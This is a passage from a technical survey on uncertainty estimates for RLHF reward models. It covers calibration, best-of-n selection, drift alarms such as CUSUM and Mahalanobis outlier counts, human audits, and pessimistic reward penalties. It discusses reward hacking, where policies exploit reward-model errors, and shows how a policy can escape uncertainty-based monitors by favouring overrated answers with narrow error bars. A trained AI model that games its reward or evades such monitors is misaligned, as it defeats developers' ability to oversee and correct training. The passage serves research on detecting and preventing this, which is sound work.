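No method was consistently best. Laplace had the highest ranking score in most settings but scored below the head ensemble when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Laplace and the head ensemble, which use frozen features, did better with a model already tuned as a reward model. The LoRA ensemble and dropout did better with a general-purpose Qwen3 model, because the team also trained the underlying network for these methods. Increasing model size brought diminishing gains.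 The team attributed this to overconfidence in larger models, as confident mistakes decreased more slowly than confident correct verdicts increased.

The results are better evidence of which verdicts each method rates as certain than of whether its standard deviations are the right size. The team used intervals of two standard deviations for the head ensemble and dropout but only half a standard deviation for Laplace. If the posteriors were accurate and Gaussian, those intervals would contain the true score 95% and 38% of the time, respectively. The multiplier is therefore a tuning constant, and it may compensate for the two distortions noted earlier: the weights omitted from the Hessian and the neglected correlation between the two scores.

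*RewardUQ* includes no reinforcement learning because the team wanted to judge the error bars apart from the many other things that affect a training run. That is a sensible way to compare methods, but nobody had optimized the RewardBench answers against the reward models under test, so the results don't show whether any of the four error bars widens as a policy drifts.

### The policy's own answers

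*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the study described earlier that uses a judge's probability of correctness as the reward, does follow a policy through training. Its judge has 26 billion parameters and assesses answers to mathematics problems. The team asked it about each answer twice, swapping the order of the options "correct" and "incorrect", and averaged the results to remove any preference for the option listed first. They then fitted a two-parameter correction on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and kept it fixed during training.

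The probability comes from a single network rather than a posterior over weights, so it mixes missing knowledge with everything else that makes an answer hard to judge. The tasks also have answer keys, which let the team label all 25,600 answers in each run.

For comparison, they trained another policy with a conventional judge built on the same underlying model. This judge saw the same prompts and got the same kind of correction, but the team read its verdict from its next-word probabilities. Over training, the first judge had an ECE of 0.074 and the conventional judge 0.141. Each figure comes from the answers of the policy trained with that judge, so the two sets of answers differ, but the gap is large. The first judge also had a better Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0.077 against 0.106). The Brier score is a useful check because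 a judge that always gives the same probability can have a perfect ECE, as in the earlier example.

The same judge did worse on difficult problems. The team trained a new policy for 50 steps on only 1,758 training problems, chosen because the earlier policy mostly failed them. The judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. It still separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89.

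A change in the success rate could explain much of this. About 36% of the answers used to fit the correction were right, compared with 17% here. If the judge's scores are distributed as before among correct answers and among incorrect ones, Bayes' rule implies that the odds of each answer being correct should be multiplied by the ratio of the new odds of success to the old, (0.17/0.83)/(0.36/0.64), or 0.36. An answer that the judge gives a 50% chance should then get only 27%. This explanation also fits the main run, where the policy succeeded more often than the models in the fitting data and the judge was slightly underconfident.

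The judge's errors matter more for a monitor than an AUROC of 0.89 suggests. It accepted about 65% of the correct answers on these problems and 9–10% of the wrong ones. Since wrong answers were five times as common, about four in ten of the answers it accepted were wrong.

The judge was also more overconfident on code than on mathematics. In a test on fixed answers, when it gave a probability above 0.9, it was right 87% of the time on mathematics but only 74% of the time on code. The team suggest that a model which reads code without running it cannot detect the edge case that will make a hidden test fail. Fitting the correction on 100 labelled code answers reduced the ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090. All the training results come from one random seed and one small policy.

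### Does posterior variance follow the gap between proxy and gold?

Few studies log a weight-based error bar throughout training and compare it with the growing gap between the proxy score and the gold reward, which would be the most direct test. The clearest example is *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, by Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024). They trained 13-billion-parameter gold models for assistant dialogue and summaries of forum posts, used them to label comparisons for 7-billion-parameter proxies, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. They then trained policies for 1,500 steps with β set to zero, which makes severe overoptimization likely, and collected answers every ten steps.

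Their error bar uses the last-layer feature vector:

u = b√(zᵀM⁻¹z), where M = λI + Σ(z⁺z⁺ᵀ + z⁻z⁻ᵀ).

The constant b scales the bar, and the sum covers the training comparisons. The formula resembles the last-layer Laplace formula, but M adds up the feature vectors of individual answers, whereas the Laplace Hessian adds up the differences between the feature vectors in each pair. So u measures whether the training data contained similar answers, not whether the comparisons determined their scores.

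Suppose that all 200 answers in 100 comparisons have a politeness feature of 1. Because politeness never differs within a pair, the comparisons provide no information about how much it is worth. With λ = 1, the Laplace approximation leaves the politeness weight with its prior variance of 1. Using M reduces that variance to 1/201, or about 0.005, if the other features average zero, because M includes all 200 polite answers. A policy that became extremely polite would therefore have a much narrower error bar under M than under Laplace. But M largely avoids the inflated uncertainty about prompt offsets, as long as the prompts resemble those in training.

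In Zhang and colleagues' plots, u rose with the gap between proxy and gold scores on both tasks. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together need about as much memory as the single 7-billion-parameter model, did worse. On summaries, its disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap, even with five members. The team suspects that the smaller models learned the preferences less well.

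This evidence is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because the gap and u both grew over the course of training. Anything else that grows during training, such as KL divergence or the number of steps, would also rise with the gap. The paper plots the relationship but does not test whether u adds anything to these simpler signals. Comparing answers from the same checkpoint would be more convincing, because the step count would be the same for all of them. Gleave and Irving made a similar comparison on a fixed dataset and found only a modest correlation between variance and error (0.36, as described earlier). A signal can easily track a policy's average drift but be of little use for identifying which of its answers are bad. Such a signal might still be good enough for deciding when to stop a run, but not for deciding which rewards to trust.

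### What selection does to an error bar

Best-of-n sampling lets us calculate exactly how selection affects calibration. Suppose a policy writes 100 answers to a prompt, and their true quality is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The largest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer scores an average of 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so they also contribute equally to the winner's score, at an average of 1.77 points each.

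A correct posterior for the answer's quality allows for this. The posterior mean is the score multiplied by 1/(1 + σ²), where σ is the assumed standard deviation of the error. With the true value, σ = 1, the winner's predicted quality is half its score, or 1.77. With σ = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.8 and the prediction is 2.84, which is too high by more than a point.

We can also build a nominal 90% interval from each estimate and see how often it contains the true quality:

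| Interval | Predicted quality of the winner | Coverage, random answers | Coverage, winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score ± 1.64 | 3.55 | 90% | 44% |
| Correct posterior: half the score ± 1.16 | 1.77 | 90% | 90% |
| Posterior assuming σ = 0.5: 0.8 × score ± 0.74 | 2.84 | 63% | 32% |

The interval around the raw score would pass any calibration test on a random sample. It contains the true quality of 90% of random answers, because the error is less than 1.64 in size 90% of the time. But that figure is an average over all scores. Coverage is 98% for answers with a score of zero and much lower for answers with very high scores, which are the ones best-of-n sampling keeps.

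The correct posterior avoids this problem because it is calibrated at each score separately. Once we know an answer's score, we learn nothing more about its quality from the fact that it beat 99 others. The posterior therefore stays calibrated under selection if the prior and the error model are both right. But they have to be right for every sort of answer the policy can write, including very rare ones.

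To see why, let 1% of answers have an odd form that the reward model judges badly, with an error of standard deviation 3. The other 99% have an error of 0.96, so the average error variance is still 1. A developer who measured it on a random sample would see nothing wrong. The posterior that assumes σ = 1 for everything still covers 90% of random answers, but selection now changes what it sees:

| | Random answer | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
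|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the odd form | 1% | 13% | 54% |
| Average score | 0 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Predicted quality | 0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Actual quality | 0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Answers with the odd form are no better than the rest, but their scores vary more, so they take a growing share of the top places as the number of answers increases. From 100 answers to 1,000, the winner's predicted quality rises by half while its actual quality falls. With 1,000 answers, a winner with the odd form scores 6.1 on average. The posterior estimate of its quality is 3.1, but its actual quality is 0.6, and the 90% interval contains the actual quality only about 12% of the time.

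An error bar that gave the odd form its own standard deviation of 3 would correct this. Multiplying the score of 6.1 by 1/(1 + 9) would then give about 0.6. Epistemic uncertainty is meant to provide this correction, since a form that makes up 1% of answers will probably be rare in the training comparisons too. A calibration test on random answers barely checks whether an error bar provides it, because 99% of those answers don't have the odd form.

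Real reward models show the same rise and fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter language model write up to 512 answers to each problem and let a reward model choose among them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues attribute these declines to the reward model choosing atypical answers from outside its training distribution. The results alone cannot confirm that explanation, but they do rule out the simple case in which the reward model's errors are independent and constant in size, because then choosing from more answers would never make the expected winner worse.

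The team's own warning signal supports their explanation. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, and took a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unusual. This method detects novelty and does not estimate a posterior over weights. In one comparison on GSM8K, they ignored the reward and picked the most typical of 512 answers. It was correct 79.8% of the time, against 71.2% for the answer the reward model scored highest. Accuracy was only 72.9% when they used the features of a randomly initialized network instead, so novelty was much more informative when measured in features the reward model had learned. However, typical answers have an advantage on these problems that typical essays are less likely to have, because a model that usually gets the arithmetic right will produce the correct solution more often than any particular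 wrong one.

A reward model's estimates of its own errors can be wrong for many reasons. Hahami and colleagues point to the labels, which usually record only the winner of each comparison, so a pair on which annotators lean 51% to 49% looks the same as one on which they agree 99% of the time. They recommend keeping the annotators' confidence and training on it with the Brier score. With enough individual votes, the usual loss also favours the true proportions, but no loss can recover them if the dataset stores only the majority's choice. Liu and colleagues count the question of how fast such errors grow once a policy optimizes against them among the most important open problems in the statistics of RLHF.

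### Answers that are wrong but look certain

Best-of-n sampling on the raw score ignores the error bar. Training that penalises large error bars favours overrated answers with small ones. Suppose the reward is the score minus one error bar, and the reward model overrates two equally bad answers, one by 3 points with an error bar of 2 and the other by 2 points with an error bar of 0.2. After the penalty, the first answer gains 1.0 point and the second gains 1.8. Training will favour the second, which anyone monitoring uncertainty would miss.

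A developer can cause the same selection without putting uncertainty into the reward, by restarting with slightly different settings each time a run sets off an alarm. The run that finally finishes may have a well-behaved policy, or one that exploits errors the alarm cannot detect. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence of good behavior when it took more attempts to get there.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained policies to find answers that one reward model rates highly and another rates poorly. They tried this on three leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. Human judges found the answers worse than ordinary ones in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model. Many of the answers were plainly defective text.

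The team also measured how well disagreement predicts quality. They trained two reward models that differed only in random seed and used a third, larger model to supply the gold score. On ordinary answers from the initial policy, disagreement was almost uncorrelated with the gold score (−0.05), but on the answers the search had found, the correlation was −0.70. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful when it is large but predicts quality poorly when it is small, so penalizing it throughout training may mostly add noise.

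The stronger correlation partly reflects how the answers were chosen. The search looked for answers that the second reward model scored low, and that model had learned from the same gold labels, so their gold scores were likely to be low too. The result is a reason to take very wide error bars seriously, but it doesn't show how often bad answers have them. The search looked for disagreement, whereas a policy may avoid it.

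The team also found that answers that fooled one of the large reward models rarely fooled the others, which suggests that combining different models would catch most of them. But they had searched for answers on which reward models differ. They acknowledge that this search can miss bad answers that every reward model rates highly, which are the ones that matter most for an alarm based on disagreement.

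Ordinary training seems to find extreme failures less often than adversarial search does. As a baseline, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against one reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. On new prompts, only 1.3% of its answers met their strict test of an above-average proxy score and a gold score about two standard deviations below average, while the adversarial search met it every time. Many of the overtrained policy's answers were still good, with small quirks such as too much formatting. A drift alarm therefore has to detect milder problems than an adversarial search produces, and the evidence above suggests that disagreement is least informative for those milder problems.

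Many of the failures the search uncovered were at least partly due to missing data. The team added about 1,000 of the answers the search found to the training comparisons, each labeled as worse than an ordinary answer, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds of this, the search no longer succeeded. On real preference data, policies trained against the new reward model kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as before. Adding more than about 1,000 answers made the policies worse, perhaps because the answers were too similar.

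That remedy depends on first finding the bad answers. When every reward model overrates a bad answer, finding it requires a judge that makes different errors, such as a person, or an answer key like the one that revealed the mistakes shared by the four developers' evaluators described earlier.

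## Turning error bars into an alarm during training

An error bar describes one answer, and even the reference policy writes a few answers whose scores have wide error bars. To tell whether the policy as a whole has drifted, a developer has to check whether wide error bars have become more common since the start of training.

### Counting uncertain answers

Before training, the developer samples answers from the reference policy to prompts held out from the reward model's training. For each answer, they record the reward model's standard deviation for the difference in reward between it and a second reference answer to the same prompt. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these values, so about 1% of reference answers exceed it. During training, they compute the same quantity for the policy's current answers, comparing each with a stored reference answer, and flag those above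 the threshold. The prompts should come from the same source in both cases, or a change in users' questions will look like a change in the policy.

Suppose each training step produces 512 answers. Without drift, the number of flagged answers has a mean of 512 × 0.01 = 5.1 and a standard deviation of √(512 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 2.25. If drift raises the flagged share to 4%, the mean becomes 20.5, nearly seven standard deviations higher.

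A count has two advantages over an average of the error bars: one very wide bar cannot dominate it, and it still works if every bar is too narrow by the same factor, because it depends only on their order. However, the threshold is an estimate. With 1,000 reference answers, only ten lie above it, and the true share of answers above it could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%. With 20,000, the standard error of that share falls to 0.07 percentage points.

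### False alarms over a long run

A common rule raises an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations above its mean, which here means 12 or more flagged answers. The exact binomial probability of this happening by chance is 0.62% per batch, which gives 31 false alarms in 5,000 steps, or one every 160 steps. A normal approximation gives only 0.13%, or about 7 false alarms, because it ignores the skew of small counts towards high values.

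Raising the limit to 18 leaves only a 3% chance of any false alarm in the whole run, but it makes the test slow to detect modest drift. If the flagged share doubles to 2%, a batch reaches 18 only 1.7% of the time, so the alarm takes 60 steps on average. The counts would average 10 instead of 5 during that time, but the rule misses this pattern because it tests each batch separately.

A sequential test adds up the evidence. One classic version, Page's CUSUM, keeps a running total S and updates it after each batch with k flagged answers:

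S ← max(0, S + 0.70k − 5.20).

The amount added is the logarithm of how many times more probable the count is at a 2% share than at 1%. Without drift it averages −1.6, so S keeps returning to zero. Once the share reaches 2%, it averages +2.0. If the alarm sounds when S reaches log(100,000), or 11.5, then without drift the evidence accumulated from any given starting step has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever triggering it. A run of 5,000 steps has 5,000 possible starting steps, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%.

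| Rule | False alarms in 5,000 steps without drift | Average wait, share rises to 2% | Average wait, share rises to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more in one batch | 31 expected | 3 steps | 1 step |
| 18 or more in one batch | 3% chance of any | 60 steps | 1.3 steps |
| CUSUM | at most 5% chance of any | 6 steps | 2 steps |

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats the start of a made-up passage within a single answer as a change to detect. It notes that CUSUM approaches the shortest delay any detector can achieve at a given false-alarm rate.

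Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated repeatedly applying an ordinary test. They drew zeros and ones with a true mean of 0.6 and computed a standard lower bound on the mean with a 10% error rate. At any one sample size, the bound was wrong about as often as intended. When they recomputed it after every observation, the chance of at least one error soon passed 10%. Dividing the allowed error among all the tests restored the guarantee but made detection much weaker, because this correction does not account for successive tests sharing most of their data.

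### Answers to one prompt are not independent

These calculations treat the 512 answers as independent, but with the grouped training described earlier, a batch might contain eight answers to each of 64 prompts. An unusual prompt can push all eight over the threshold. An unusual stored reference answer can do the same, because all eight leads share it.

In the extreme case, the eight answers to a prompt are always flagged together or not at all. Two unusual prompts are then enough to reach the alarm threshold of 12 flagged answers. This happens in 13% of batches without any drift, so the three-standard-deviation rule would give about 670 false alarms in 5,000 steps. In milder cases, a correlation of ρ between the flags within a group multiplies the variance of the count by 1 + 7ρ. With ρ = 0.3, the standard deviation is 4.0 instead of 2.25.

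The simplest remedy is to draw many reference batches with the same structure, 64 prompts with eight answers each, and set the alarm level from how much their counts vary. Using one answer per prompt also removes the problem, but it discards seven-eighths of the data.

### Error bars as distances

Many drift detectors measure how far an answer's feature vector z lies from familiar ones, without using a posterior over weights. This is closely related to the last-layer Laplace variance zᵀH⁻¹z, which is the squared distance of z from the origin, with H setting the scale in each direction. Replacing z with z − z′ gives the squared distance between the feature vectors of two answers.

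To see what the units are, let C be the average of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over the n training comparisons. If the weight w = p(1 − p) is roughly the same for all of them and the prior precision λ is small, H is about nwC, and

Var[r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] ≈ D²/(nw), where D² = (z − z′)ᵀC⁻¹(z − z′).

D is a Mahalanobis distance, which divides the difference in each direction by its typical size in the training data. With 4,096 features, D² averages 4,096 over the training pairs. With 62,000 comparisons and w = 0.2, the standard deviation of a typical lead is √(4,096/12,400), or 0.57. If the answers are twice as far apart, it is 1.15. A threshold on D therefore flags the same answers as a threshold on the Laplace error bar.

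Ordinary distances lack this property. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 in the training differences and another has 0.1. A difference of (10, 0) has an ordinary length of 10 but a Mahalanobis length of only 1. A difference of (2, 0.5) has an ordinary length of 2.1 but a Mahalanobis length of 5, because the second feature rarely differed by as much as 0.5 in training.

### InfoRM's count of outliers

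Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a drift alarm on this kind of distance. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses the language model's last hidden representation into a latent vector of 128 or 256 numbers before computing the score. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number, and training penalizes the network when this distribution departs from a standard Gaussian. Keeping information about an answer therefore incurs a penalty, which encourages the network to keep only what helps predict people's preferences.

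The monitor encodes answers from the reference policy and estimates their mean μ and covariance Σ in the latent space. It then computes the squared Mahalanobis distance of each new answer's latent vector s:

d² = (s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ).

If the reference vectors are Gaussian, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per latent number. With 128 latent numbers, d² has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 16, and it exceeds 168 only 1% of the time. The Mahalanobis Outlier Proportion (MOP) is the share of current answers whose d² exceeds that threshold.

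The chi-squared cutoff is fragile with so many dimensions. If the spread of every latent number grew by 15%, the average d² would be 169 and about half of all answers would count as outliers. Estimation error can have the same effect. The covariance matrix has 8,256 distinct entries, and if a developer estimated them from 500 reference answers, new answers from an unchanged policy would have an average d² of about 173. Miao and colleagues discard extreme reference answers to make the rest look more Gaussian, which could make Σ too small and also raise the false-alarm rate. Setting the cutoff at the 99th percentile of d² on separate reference answers avoids these problems.

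The team trained policies based on four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tracked the MOP on three sets of prompts. With an ordinary reward model, the MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. In the later stages, GPT-4 also judged the policies' answers less favorably against those of the reference policy. For one of the four models, the team extended the test to 15 sets of prompts and reported the same pattern. InfoRM separately monitored policies trained on another reward model, so a developer could use it this way without changing the reward.

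These experiments had no gold reward. GPT-4 also decided which individual answers counted as reward hacking, and its instructions covered severe repetition, needless refusals and going off topic. Error bars detect such broad changes most easily, so the results provide little evidence about subtler errors.

The choice of both space and distance mattered. Euclidean and cosine distances did not separate hacked answers from normal ones in InfoRM's latent space. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's feature space did not reliably indicate hacking, so a developer can't assume that the same alarm will work on an existing reward model. Compression also makes the network more likely to discard a feature that a policy later exploits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects to all feature distances because only a few features usually distinguish unfamiliar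 inputs from familiar ones, and a developer can't tell which ones without examples of the unfamiliar inputs.

Miao and colleagues argue that penalizing the distance from μ is equivalent to penalizing uncertainty about the reward model's weights. Their proof assumes that the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from the reference policy, but two answers to the same prompt usually have a lot in common. Like the error bar that Zhang and colleagues used, the distance can therefore stay small for a common feature, such as politeness, even if the comparisons contain no evidence of that feature's value.

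### When two signals disagree

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a case in which feature distance and ensemble disagreement moved in opposite directions. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy directly on comparisons, each with a different value of the KL coefficient β. They then trained each version further against the average score of three small reward models, using grade-school math problems with known answers.

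| β | Cosine distance from the reward model's training data | Ensemble disagreement (SD) | Reported hacking damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | between the other two | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The policy with the highest β produced answers closest to the average training answer, so a monitor based on cosine distance would have rated it the safest, but ensemble disagreement ranked it the riskiest, which is consistent with the reported damage.

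This is thin evidence that disagreement is the better signal. With only three settings, a random ordering would match the damage perfectly one time in six, so the paper's claims of statistical significance are unfounded. The distances describe the policies before the further training, while the disagreement appears to be an average over that training. The paper also contradicts itself. Its conclusion and the caption of its mechanism diagram place the high-β answers outside the reward model's training distribution, but its results place them closer to it. The proposed cause is that a higher β makes a policy's output less varied, but the measured variety was nearly the same in all three versions, and the proof in the appendix implies the opposite effect.

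The damage figures are also doubtful. They sum the positive part of the gap between proxy and true reward, after dividing each reward by its starting value plus a tiny constant. In the low-β run, this gap reached about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain that, because dividing a later accuracy of 36% by the constant gives about 3 million.

Even so, the conflict between the two signals is plausible. Cosine distance from an average ignores how much each feature varied in training, so an answer can be close to the average and still differ in a direction that the comparisons barely constrain. The feature-based error bar and the small ensemble also disagreed when Zhang and colleagues compared them on summaries, though there the ensemble did worse. Neither signal is reliable enough to justify ignoring the other.

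### An alarm for novelty is not an alarm for error

All these signals measure unfamiliarity, and a policy's outputs can become unfamiliar because the policy is improving. In the main training run of *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the policy's answers grew longer, but the added length did not increase the reward. An alarm sensitive to length could have gone off while the judge was still reliable.

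Podkopaev and Ramdas call such shifts benign and argue that an alarm should ignore them. They trained a small network on clean images of digits and then distorted the images in several ways. Only moving the digits within the frame consistently harmed accuracy, although to a person it looked like the mildest distortion. On photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently caused a significant loss of reliability.

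The opposite failure, where the error bars are small but the reward model is wrong, is more dangerous. As the Laplace section explained, the best-fitting reward model can change as the policy drifts while the posterior stays concentrated on the old one. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that even unlimited training data would not fix this. The error bars would shrink to zero, but the reward model would still be wrong.

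### Auditing current answers with fresh labels

To test directly whether the reward model still works, the developer pairs some of the policy's current answers with reference answers, asks people which answer in each pair is better, and checks how often the reward model's scores match their choices.

Smaller falls in accuracy take more labels to detect. The table gives the number of labels needed to detect a fall 90% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm from a single audit. The starting accuracy in the table is 76%, about what Dai and colleagues measured on supported answers. In the last column, a random 33.6% of the labels are wrong, the same share as in Aouad and colleagues' experiment.

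| Accuracy falls to | Labels needed if all are correct | Labels needed if a third are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 55 | 600 |
| 66% | 170 | 1,950 |
| 71% | 660 | 7,800 |

Careful labels make it easy to detect a fall to 58%, the accuracy that Dai and colleagues found on unsupported answers. Noisy labels are a serious obstacle because they shrink the visible change, so a ten-point fall in accuracy shows up as only 3.3 points. It may therefore be better to have several people judge each pair than to collect single judgments on more pairs.

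The audit should also test the alarm itself. If the alarm flags 4% of answers, a random sample of 200 will contain only about eight of them. It is more informative to label 100 flagged answers and 100 others, then weight the two error rates by 4% and 96% to get the overall rate. Three possible results call for different responses:

| Wrong verdicts, 100 flagged answers | Wrong verdicts, 100 others | Overall error rate | Likely meaning |
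|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 24% | The new answers are unfamiliar but harmless |
| 42 | 24 | 25% | The alarm is finding real errors |
| 42 | 40 | 40% | The policy exploits errors that the alarm mostly misses |

A purely random audit would barely distinguish the first two cases. The third is the reason to label unflagged answers too, even when the alarm has not gone off. People may need to see answers from early and late checkpoints side by side. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a single answer can look fluent and that the shortcut may be visible only in such a comparison.

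The same labels can recalibrate the reward model's probabilities. Suppose it gives its preferred answer an 80% chance in a group of flagged pairs but is right only 60% of the time. An 80% chance corresponds to a lead of 1.39 points and a 60% chance to 0.41, so dividing the leads of flagged answers by 3.4 would correct their average confidence. Unflagged answers need their own constant, because using one for all answers would have the same weakness as temperature scaling. The correction is rough, since with 100 labels the observed 60% has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, and raising or lowering it by that much changes the divisor to 2.3 or 6.8. It also becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

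Repeated audits again risk false alarms, and Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their test for this case. They compute an upper bound on the model's original error rate from a labelled sample, and a lower bound on its current error rate that stays valid however often anyone checks it. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance, such as five percentage points. If the error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a limit set in advance. In their simulations with 1,000 original labels, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate.

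When the data drift, this test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long good stretch can hide a recent decline. Suppose the error rate is 24% for 40 equal-sized audits and then jumps to 42%. The running average does not pass 29% until 16 audits later. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every audit and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This method reacts to recent answers but no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, false alarms are guaranteed only to be at least 100 audits apart on average.

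## Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

After an alarm, a person has to decide how to respond. A developer can instead change the training itself, by lowering the reward of any answer whose score is uncertain. A policy trained on this pessimistic reward gets less reward for answers unlike the reward model's training data, so training pushes it towards them less strongly. Deciding how much to subtract is difficult.

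### Deriving the penalty

Hahami and colleagues treat an answer's reward r as a random quantity with distribution p, such as the posterior from a Laplace approximation or the scores of an ensemble. They imagine an adversary who can replace p with any other distribution Q, but who pays β KL(Q ‖ p) for the change. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }.

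To solve this, let C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define a tilted distribution Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β)/C, which gives low rewards more weight than p does. Rearranging that definition to isolate r and substituting it into the total gives

E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) = −β log C + β KL(Q ‖ Q*).

The last term is zero when Q equals Q* and positive otherwise, so the minimum is

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If p is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², this becomes r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

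Subtracting uncertainty from the reward is a separate decision that Bayesian reasoning alone doesn't require. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic reward, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], by treating the choice of answer as probabilistic inference. Uncertainty raises this reward. Subtracting uncertainty instead makes sense because optimization favors answers that the reward model overrates.

### Three rules from one formula

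Researchers had already used three simple rules for ensembles, and each is a special case of the formula or an approximation to it. The mean rule averages the members' scores, which is the formula's limit as β approaches infinity and the adversary changes nothing. The worst-member rule takes the lowest score, which is the limit as β approaches zero. The variance-penalty rule subtracts λ times the variance of the members' scores from their mean. (In this section, λ is this penalty weight, not the prior precision.) The variance-penalty rule matches the formula exactly if the scores are Gaussian and λ = 1/(2β).

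Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 3 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 2 and the sample variance is 4.44.

| β | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Exact pessimistic reward | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 97% | −0.42 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | almost 100% | −1.60 | −6.9 |

The two versions agree when β is large. At β = 0.25, the Gaussian version gives the answer a reward almost five points below the lowest score from any member. The exact version only reweights the members' scores, so it can never go below the lowest one. With a small ensemble, this tends to make it too lenient, because the sample may miss lower possible rewards. Hahami and colleagues recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, but this is safe only when the members' spread is small compared with β.

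The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. At β = 1, the rewards from eight of the members would multiply this answer's probability by 20, and those from the other two would multiply it by 0.14. The mean rule uses the geometric mean of these factors, which is 7.4. The pessimistic reward uses their harmonic mean, 0.66, so two low scores out of ten are enough to make the answer less likely than before. The optimistic reward uses their ordinary average, 16.

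The rules also differ in how they are affected by the arbitrary zero of each member's scores. If one member scores every answer to a prompt five points lower than the others do, the worst-member rule uses only that member's scores. A variance penalty works better if the uncertainty about the prompt's offset is independent of everything else, because that uncertainty then adds the same amount to the penalty for every answer to the prompt. In the worked example from the Laplace section, the variance of the score was 9.05 for the familiar style and 13.05 for the unseen one. These differ by 4.0, as do the variances of the leads. If one standard deviation were subtracted instead, the penalties for the two answers would differ by only 0.6 points, although the standard deviations of their leads differ by 1.8.

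The penalty under the worst-member rule depends on the number of members, so that number is a setting even though the rule appears to need no tuning. For independent, normally distributed scores, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 20 is 1.87 below.

### Early tests

Coste, Anwar and colleagues ran the first systematic test of these rules on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in some runs flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They trained five small proxy reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, on these labels. The five started from the same pretrained model, used the same data, and differed only in random seed. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

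In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules beat a single reward model. The final gold score was about 30% higher with clean labels and 75% higher with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where the gold score's zero lies, so their direction is more meaningful than their size. The worst-member and variance-penalty rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean rule overoptimized with noisy labels.

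Overoptimization was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning, where the two pessimistic rules only reduced it when used without a KL penalty. Adding a small penalty, β = 0.01, eliminated it without a noticeable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 for the same effect, and the policy then improved much less. Pessimism and the KL penalty therefore seem to work better together than either does alone. The benefit persisted when Coste and colleagues used reward models about as large as the policy.

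With noisy labels, variance across the five ensemble members rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean reward, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The penalty therefore limited variance, but variance would also have stayed low if the policy had moved to errors that all five members shared, so the gold scores are the more important evidence.

Yang and colleagues repeated the best-of-n test with Laplace-LoRA in place of an ensemble. Their proxy had 70 million parameters and the policy again had 1.4 billion. They generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and subtracted either k standard deviations or k times the variance from each score, with k from 1 to 10. Without a penalty, the gold reward eventually began to fall as n grew, and at that stage both penalties gave considerably better results. The variance penalty did slightly better at smaller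 n and worked with larger values of k, up to 30. The arbitrary offsets described above may be part of the reason, but the experiment did not test this.

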